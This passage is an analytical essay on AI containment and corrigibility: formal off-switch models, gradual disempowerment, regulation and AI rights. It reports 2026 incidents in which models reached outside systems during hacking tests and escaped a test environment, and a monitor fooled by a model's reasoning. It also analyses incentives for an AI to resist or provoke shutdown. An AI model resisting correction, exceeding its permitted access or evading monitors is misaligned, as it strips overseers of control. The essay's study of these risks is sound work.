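Most of these concepts could have come from outside the mailing lists. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing mentioned cutting the power to keep machines subservient. In 1970, Good described a machine that influences the choice of its own operators, and in 1993 Vinge wrote about a prisoner giving "helpful advice". Some academics had also written about the subject. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989, De Garis (1990) discussed the moral dilemmas of ultra-intelligent machines and expected them to lead to the main global political issue of the next century.

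Ordinary computer security is an especially plausible alternative source for the idea of boxing an AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of how to run somebody else's program without letting it leak information. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treated an AI as a special case of untrusted code and showed how the problem could arise during routine testing. Its example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. The AI could use the same bugs to set its score to the largest number the game can store, then look for flaws in the computer running the game to raise the score further.

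This scenario doesn't require a keeper to let the AI out or an AI that resents anyone. A programmer who had never heard of the Extropians could have thought of it. Babcock and colleagues also wanted records that the AI couldn't alter, which *Creating Friendly AI* had recommended in 2001. But protecting records from tampering is normal security practice, so this similarity is almost no evidence of influence.

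Later work on persuasion drew on Yudkowsky's AI-box games and other people's versions of them. Security engineers already knew that intruders sometimes talk staff into giving away passwords. The games added an example in which the keeper knew what the other player wanted and had agreed to refuse it.

The lists probably did more to keep people working on these questions than to supply them with new ideas. Chalmers thought academics had largely ignored Good's 1965 article, despite Good's eminence. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sandberg kept thinking about the same problems for years and argued with one another in public while few universities were interested. Somebody would still have proposed a box for AI without the lists, but it is less likely that the same small group would have been ready to publish on orthogonality, oracles and corrigibility, all within about three years.

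### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the later concept most strongly connected to one person's earlier work, Yudkowsky's. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which he co-wrote, gave the name to an AI that cooperates with its creators when they try to correct it. Such an AI lets them change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure that any AI it builds is correctable too. *New paper* (2014), the announcement by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), called this a new problem area.

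In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky tried to design an AI that would accept correction, before this problem became known as corrigibility. He also warned there against piling up safeguards. Soares and colleagues later illustrated that warning with a toaster design that burns the bread. Engineers shouldn't fix it, they wrote, by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil.

The 2015 paper doesn't cite *Creating Friendly AI*, whose positive proposals Yudkowsky had largely disowned by 2006, and it sets a stricter requirement. In 2001 he expected a Friendly AI to decide when its programmers had delayed it long enough. The 2015 paper requires an AI to preserve its programmers' ability to stop it, and treats failure to achieve this as sufficient reason to abandon a project.

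Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, an AI with a shutdown button. They wanted goals that would make the AI:

1. shut down when somebody presses the button;
2. have no reason to prevent a press;
3. have no reason to cause one;
4. build only helpers and successors that also obey the button;
5. otherwise do its normal job as well as possible.

Satisfying all five is surprisingly hard. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot expects to win 100 games if it keeps running, with each win worth one point, and its designers give it points for shutting down when someone presses its off button. If they give it 50 points, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If they give it 150, it would rather be off, and might behave alarmingly so that somebody presses the button. At exactly 100 it has no preference. Tim Tyler had suggested the same balance in his talk on stopping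 superintelligence.

The robot's prospects change as it works, so the balance has to change too. Let $U_N$ score the AI's normal job and $U_S$ score a proper shutdown, and let $a$ be its first action. A technique of Armstrong's suggests the following goal:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

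The correction $f(a)$ makes the two cases equally attractive to the AI on average, whatever it does first. After someone presses the button, the correction is fixed, so the AI can only improve its score by shutting down properly.

This fails because the AI won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its helpers under control. If it writes software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take an extra minute, it won't spend that minute. The mathematics therefore doesn't resolve Tyler's worry about an AI's "minions".

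The other failure is that the AI may arrange for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. Suppose the AI will gain 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the AI 10 after a press as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, because it will get 10 however the coin lands. In a more serious case, an AI like this could arrange to do something destructive whenever it got bad news, to make people shut it down.

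Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had solved the problem. They also doubted that an AI would become corrigible just because it was uncertain about its goals. Such uncertainty had been an important part of Yudkowsky's remedy in 2001.

### A machine that gains by asking

A year later, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how uncertainty can affect a robot that wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action it has thought of at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Acting at once in effect disables the off switch.

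Let $u$ be the value of the action to the human, and count switching off as zero. If the robot acts, it expects $E[u]$, the average of $u$ over everything it thinks possible. On its own, then, the best it can expect is $E[u]$ or zero, whichever is larger. Now suppose that it waits and that the human knows $u$. A rational human lets it act if $u$ is positive and switches it off if $u$ is negative, so the result is $\max(u,0)$. This is never less than $u$ and never less than zero. The same must be true of the averages:

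$$E[\max(u,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[u],0)$$

The robot never expects to lose by waiting. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The human is worth 4 points to the robot because she prevents the harm it would otherwise risk. For this robot, a request to shut down is evidence that its action would be harmful, much as the programmer's objection was for the AI that ran the reservoir. The same request would give Omohundro's chess robot a stronger reason to disable its switch. The basic idea resembles the one in *Creating Friendly AI*, but the later version states exactly when it works.

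This stops working if the robot is certain about $u$. If it is certain that $u$ is +10, for example, it expects 10 whether it acts or waits, so even a tiny loss from waiting will make it act. In the original example, it would stop asking if the delay lowered its expected payoff by more than 4.

It can also stop working if the human makes mistakes. Let $p$ be the robot's confidence that the action is good, at least 50%, and let $q$ be the chance that the human judges correctly, whether the action is good or bad. With the same values of +10 and −10, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and waiting is worth $10(p+q-1)$, so waiting is better only if $q$ is greater than $p$. For a robot that is 60% confident, acting has an expected value of 2. It will defer to someone who is right 70% of the time, because waiting is then worth 3, but not to someone who is right half the time, because waiting is then worth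 only 1. If its confidence rises to 95%, it will defer only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time.

This is fine if the robot's confidence is justified, since people are then better off if it acts. But $p$ is the robot's own estimate, and an overconfident robot will ignore a human who knows better, which is when people most need the switch. The AI Yudkowsky described in 2001 would have reached a similar point once it thought it could predict everything its programmers might say.

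Soares and colleagues had already described a further problem. If designers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them, it will be uncertain whether stimulants or opiates work better, and it will learn from people's reactions. But it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. It isn't uncertain about whether inner satisfaction is the right goal, and its designers can't correct the instruction that gave it that goal.

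The human in the game also has to know what the action is worth. That is reasonable if a robot is about to vacuum a rug, but much less so if an AI is about to reorganise an electricity grid and is also the human's main source of information about what will happen.

### Corrigibility research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since made the models more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem so that $u$ is drawn at random and only the human sees it. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer to remove an AI's incentive to resist changes to its goals and proved results about it in a formal model. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) worked on formal definitions of control and described a corrigible agent as one that follows an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.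 The condition on influence matters because an AI can obey every instruction and still be dangerous if it has talked its overseer into giving them.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's actions as signals from which the robot estimates her preferences. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about her preferences. Even that uncertainty may not be enough, as when the 60% confident robot ignores someone who is right half the time. The paper leaves open how to give an AI starting beliefs that favour deference, and what happens when the robot and the human interact repeatedly.

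In January 2026, Nayebi (2026) still started from the five requirements of 2015. He presented corrigibility as a more neutral target than human values, because designers can ask an AI to remain correctable without first specifying everything people care about. The requirements remain in use, but researchers have not agreed on a general way to meet them.

It is also unclear how much of the theory applies to present AI systems. The 2015 paper is about an agent that maximises a fixed score, whereas in the recent shutdown tests a few sentences of plain English often made a language model stop. Developers can also correct a model without its cooperation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Corrigibility will matter more if future systems can interfere with such decisions.

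Repeated interaction, which remains unsolved, is the case closest to how people use these systems. Someone who has approved a hundred good actions in a row is likely to check the next one less carefully. If she ends up approving everything, the expected value of waiting for the robot in the example is only 2, the same as for acting alone, so the robot gains nothing by keeping the switch.

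## Which objections were dropped without an answer

Most of the objections that list members left unanswered concern the human side of the off switch, where one weakness is a person who approves whatever an AI asks for. List members wrote much less about that side than about the machine. Of the five objections below, they refuted only part of one, Brown's charge that choosing an AI's values amounts to mind control. They set another aside because it didn't apply to a superintelligence, and barely discussed two more. They treated the last, about rival developers, mainly as a reason to hurry.

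### A box for an AI that is only slightly superhuman

Brown and Yudkowsky conceded in 1998 and 1999 that a box might hold an AI somewhat smarter than people, and Bostrom thought that confinement and monitoring should be enough for one of roughly human ability. Nobody refuted this. The subject seems to have lapsed because the members most interested in AI expected AI to pass through that stage too quickly for it to matter. In 2001 Yudkowsky was telling designers to plan for the stage to last weeks or hours.

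The stage has lasted for years, and companies now have to argue in public that their models are safe to run during it. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out such an argument. Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do much harm unnoticed. It later argues that its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model has faults the company knows about. It thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to work if a model has a severe hidden fault that affects everything it does.

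METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checked this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the models' training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

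METR's finding gives the old objection only weak support. The objection's defenders claimed that restraint would work on a moderately capable AI. The finding is closer to evidence that the AI couldn't have done much even if it were free, so it is a poor test of whether restraint works.

AI systems are also becoming more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up research on AI itself. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

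Containment failed several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. The company later found a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic said it believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

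Neither side of the 1998 argument predicted this very well. The models didn't have to persuade anyone or defeat any security to reach the internet, because someone had left access open by mistake. Atkins could say that his sealed room would have held them, but he had also assumed that people would follow strict procedures, and here neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests noticed the mistake in time. In a separate case, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, several models did break out of an isolated test environment, so Brown was right to worry about software too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a third case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected a Claude model to the internet for a test and the model took actions there that nobody had authorised.

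An off switch would probably have worked in Anthropic's four incidents, since the company found no sign that the models were trying to evade oversight. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which was enough time to stop it, but nobody knew there was a reason to. One incident took place in January and was discovered only in August, because Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 records, missed it. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The shutdown argument has always depended on people noticing the danger in time, and in these incidents they didn't, even though the models weren't hiding anything.

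One of the four models broke into other people's systems only after trying and failing to abandon its task. Omohundro had worried about machines that refuse to stop, but this one seems to have had no way to stop, which is a much easier problem to fix.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. In September it decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The models had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Crocker's keeper would also have had difficulty judging an AI by what it said it believed.

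Anthropic also tested its monitoring programs on the incidents. One that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led it to classify the model's actions as harmless activity in a simulation. This is a small, real example of an AI's words getting past a guard, although the guard was another program and the model wasn't trying to persuade it. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. So restraint can help considerably in controlling AIs of this kind, if somebody checks that it is switched on and doesn't simply accept the AI's explanation of what it is doing.

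### Guards with an institution behind them

Sandberg suggested a committee of gatekeepers in July 2002, but discussion of the idea stopped almost at once. Yudkowsky was answering people who said that no AI could persuade *them*, so he did not address those who already distrusted a lone guard. Nobody on the list discussed that position at any length.

Sandberg, who uses the name Arenamontanus online, returned to the subject on a forum for players of a science fiction game. He made a comparison with prisons, which he credited to a colleague, and came to think that an institution could "amplify" individually weak people into a stronger system. Other posters suggested how to do this for an AI. Decivre pointed out that therapists talk to prisoners all the time but never carry the keys. Byzantine Laser wanted people who had little or no contact with the AI to control its computers, especially their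 links to the outside.

In the AI-Box games, the person who listens to the AI can also free it. These suggestions give those roles to different people. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of persuading the person who talks to it, and that person then has a 10% chance of persuading a colleague who holds the key and never reads the AI's messages. The AI gets out 6% of the time. The 10% figure may be too low, because the AI could coach the first person on what to say, but it could no longer adjust its argument as the colleague reacts.

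Sandberg saw the limits of this. Like Brown, he worried about what people might do with an AI's programs and advice, so he suggested sending its answers to somebody other than the person who had asked. He also thought that badly organised groups could be very stupid, and that building clever ones was "a black art we do not yet understand". Since nobody could prove that any arrangement would hold a superintelligence, the guards would never know whether they were prudent or wasting effort.

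The posters also didn't discuss a weakness in the comparison with prisons. A prison governor loses nothing by keeping a murderer locked up, but an AI company makes money by putting its AI to work, so it wants its guards to decide quickly that the AI is safe to release. Prisons deal with conflicts of interest partly through outside inspectors, so it matters how independent the inspectors of AI companies are.

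Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, but it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. It included examples that the public version left out, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had cut something. But Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts mean readers have to take METR's word. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could check the evidence a second time without publishing it or revealing anything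 to competitors.

Companies also have to explain their own failures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy. One is that Anthropic told Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, and later retreated from that claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The correction came from Anthropic's own further investigation. This counts in favour of institutions, because a lone gatekeeper who misjudged an AI would have had nobody else to review the decision.

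Companies have adopted much of what Sandberg wanted. Anthropic's safeguards include isolated computers, programs that block dangerous actions and reviews of proposed code changes. It is still unknown whether a whole organisation can resist an AI that is trying to persuade it, and the five games from the 2000s provide almost no evidence on this.

### When switching off costs too much

Members of the Extropians list didn't really take up the dependence argument in 2000, because Joy's article led them to argue about bans and Kaczynski instead. Tymes did expect people to protect machines they found useful, but this didn't worry him.

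Researchers returned to the subject 25 years later under a different name. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever plots against them. Roughly, the argument is this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because they can't function without people's work, taxes and cooperation.
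2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Companies and governments that hold back lose ground to those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them.
5. People then find it harder to put one institution right by using another. If AI-run companies dominate the economy, for example, they will also have great influence over the government that is supposed to regulate them.

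A general strike would soon force a government to negotiate if it got 70% of its revenue by taxing people's work. If machines did most of the work and taxes on human labour supplied only 5% of the revenue, the government could wait for the strikers to give up.

Kaczynski expected people to become unable to live without the machines, while Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to become able to manage without people. The two could easily happen together. People's dependence would make switching off the machines very harmful, and the off switch would be controlled by organisations that have less and less reason to care what most people want.

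The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Pensioners do very little paid work in most democracies, yet governments look after them because they vote. If people keep their votes and their property, they may not need to be useful. They could also ask their own AIs to warn them when they were losing influence and help them regain it. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that votes are worth less when AI shapes what voters read and believe. The warnings might not help much either, since a company that acted on them would lose customers to competitors that didn't. So the argument shows only that people could lose control.

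Individuals may not notice when an AI distorts their beliefs, values or actions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that this might be happening. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect the problem would be misled.

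Something like Tymes's prediction came true on a small scale in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, including some who thought of the old model as a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o had not resisted or asked anyone for help. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by OpenAI's count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

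By the standards of Kaczynski's argument, GPT-4o was easy to shut down, because people didn't depend on it for essentials such as electricity and its users had a newer model. It still took two attempts. The company had no urgent reason to insist, and it might well have held firm if the old model had been dangerous. But now that it has seen how its customers react, it will probably want stronger evidence of danger before it tries again.

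### Who gives the order?

Berglas pointed out in 2008 that nobody can simply turn off a computer that belongs to another company or government. Rogers and Leitl had argued in 2000 about whether anyone could police AI research. Members took rivalry seriously, but they mostly used it to argue that careful people should build AI first. This answered people who wanted one group to stop, but left open who could stop all of them. Members, many of them libertarians, had little patience for that question.

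Legislators have begun to deal with the problem of dependence. The European Union's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A program that balances an electricity grid isn't in a safe state if it just shuts off, so its makers have to plan for what happens after somebody presses the button.

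Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, such as hiring staff or running essential services, rather than on how capable it is. The duty was due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

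In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

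| Measure | What it would let somebody stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stop function | One high-risk system, on the decision of the person overseeing it | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| SB 1047 | All copies of a very large model that its developer controls | Vetoed in 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act | A model that the government considers dangerous | Proposal in Congress |
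| MONITOR Act | The same, and any advanced model released without approval | Proposal in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | The same as the FRONTIER Act, and growth in capabilities beyond a set limit | Discussion draft |

A developer may use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic's risk report rates a catastrophe from customers' use as less likely than one from use inside the company. A regulator who can act only when a model goes on sale therefore could not act during the period that worries Anthropic more. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with this because it would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

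A national law cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, or switch off one that runs in another country, so a regulator that orders the local developer to stop may still leave the danger in place. This is the old problem of rivals, and it now divides people who broadly agree that AI is dangerous.

Calvin also complains that Anthropic, in its revised safety policy, gives up its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz also prints Amodei's reply, in which he defends the change as necessary flexibility. Amodei argues that a careful company pushes the whole industry to behave better, and has far more influence if it is among the leaders.

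Suppose, as an illustration, that a careful company has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its less careful rival has a 20% chance, independently. The chance of at least one disaster is 24%. To work out how that would change if the careful company stopped, one would have to know how its presence was affecting the rival.

| Effect of the careful company on its rival | Rival's risk once the careful company stops | Total risk if both continue | Total risk if the careful company stops |
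|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| Its good example makes the rival safer | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| Its competition makes the rival hurry | 10% | 24% | 10% |

Amodei needs the second row to be true. He can point to laws that Anthropic supported and to precautions that cost it money, but these are evidence of Anthropic's own conduct, and which row is true depends on how everyone else behaves. Calvin's list includes the company's enormous orders for computing power and its heavy spending on faster AI research, which fit the third row better. Both effects could be real, and no one has measured which is larger.

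In the first row, one company stopping alone removes a sixth of the danger. If both companies stop, the danger disappears in all three rows, so a joint agreement looks much better than stopping alone. Anthropic says it wants a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing AI development. Its own draft bill, which leaked in 2026, drew criticism on this point. Calvin thought the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's AI, and that it seemed designed to prevent individual states from doing so. Mowshowitz found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than passing nothing. List members had also been unable to agree on who should hold the power to stop AI, and most of them didn't want anyone to hold it.

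### Does the prisoner have a case?

Nobody on the list really answered Brown's claim of December 1998 that a boxed AI would be a slave with a good case to make in court and in the press. Atkins replied only about locks and procedures. In 1999 Bostrom did answer Brown's related charge of mind control, by distinguishing between choosing the values of a new mind and changing those of an existing one. After another member made a similar point, Brown called it "rather disturbing", reserved judgement and asked what others thought.

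Bostrom's answer covers designing an AI but not confining one. An AI running in a box already exists, so by his distinction it may have rights, and confining it could violate them. The discussion moved on to whether values would stay stable, and nobody returned to confinement. Yudkowsky offered a partial answer in December 2008, in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that the first powerful AI should not be a person, partly because its makers couldn't undo creating one. This would remove the problem, but nobody knows how to tell whether a program is a person.

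Lawyers took more interest than the list did in the legal status of AIs. In *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, Sudia (2004) surveyed the legal questions that smarter-than-human minds would raise and considered giving such minds legal recognition. In 2005 a mock court in Florida heard the case of an AI that asked to stay "alive" against its designers' wishes, and the Terasem Movement (2006) published the brief for the AI.

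In 2022 there was a real attempt very much like the one Brown had described, with a sympathetic insider and press coverage. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA, a chatbot he had been testing, was sentient, and that he had found it a lawyer because it had asked for one. Google put Lemoine on leave and then dismissed him, and LaMDA remained at Google. Brown had expected the AI to win in court because its claim to be a person would be true. Few experts believed that LaMDA was a person, so we can't learn much from the case about an AI with a better claim. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, in 2022 and 2024 respectively.

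Some companies have nonetheless started to act as if their models might matter morally. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the ban is for extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, believes AIs are not conscious and don't suffer.

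Suleyman's second objection bears more directly on the off switch. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (TechSpot, 2026) reports his view that protecting the welfare of models is "very dangerous". He argues that if developers tell a model during training that its welfare matters, it will become very hard to control.

This could be true even if AIs aren't conscious, since a model can learn to act as if its survival matters without feeling anything. It is a weaker objection to the October ban, which restricts what customers do and doesn't require the model to value itself. A model might still draw conclusions from text about the ban in its training data. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, telling only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how readily they accept shutdown. The shutdown experiments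 so far give Suleyman only limited support, because much of the resistance they recorded came from models trying to finish a task or preserve something useful to people.

Peter Salib, a law professor, draws the opposite conclusion about safety. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he argues that AIs would be less likely to attack people if they could make contracts, own property and sue. An AI with nothing to lose has little reason to keep the peace. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of gaining an AI something worth 100 points, so that attacking is worth 30 on average. Peace might be worth 5 to an AI that works for nothing until somebody deletes it, but 40 to one that can keep what it earns, so the second AI does better by trading.

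The bargain holds only while the AI is fairly weak or trade is very profitable. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 60%, an attack is worth 60 and the same rights no longer keep it peaceful. Rights would also make the AI harder to switch off in the meantime. An AI with money can rent computers for copies of itself, and one that can sue can ask a judge to forbid the shutdown, which is the lawsuit Brown predicted.

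Anthropic adopted an easier measure in November 2025, when it promised to keep the stored parameters of every model it had released for at least as long as the company exists. Shutting down a stored model is then more like a pause than a death, because somebody could restart it if it turned out to have been wronged. A false alarm is also less harmful to everyone else, so a person who isn't sure whether an AI is dangerous, or whether it can suffer, has much less reason to hesitate before switching it off.
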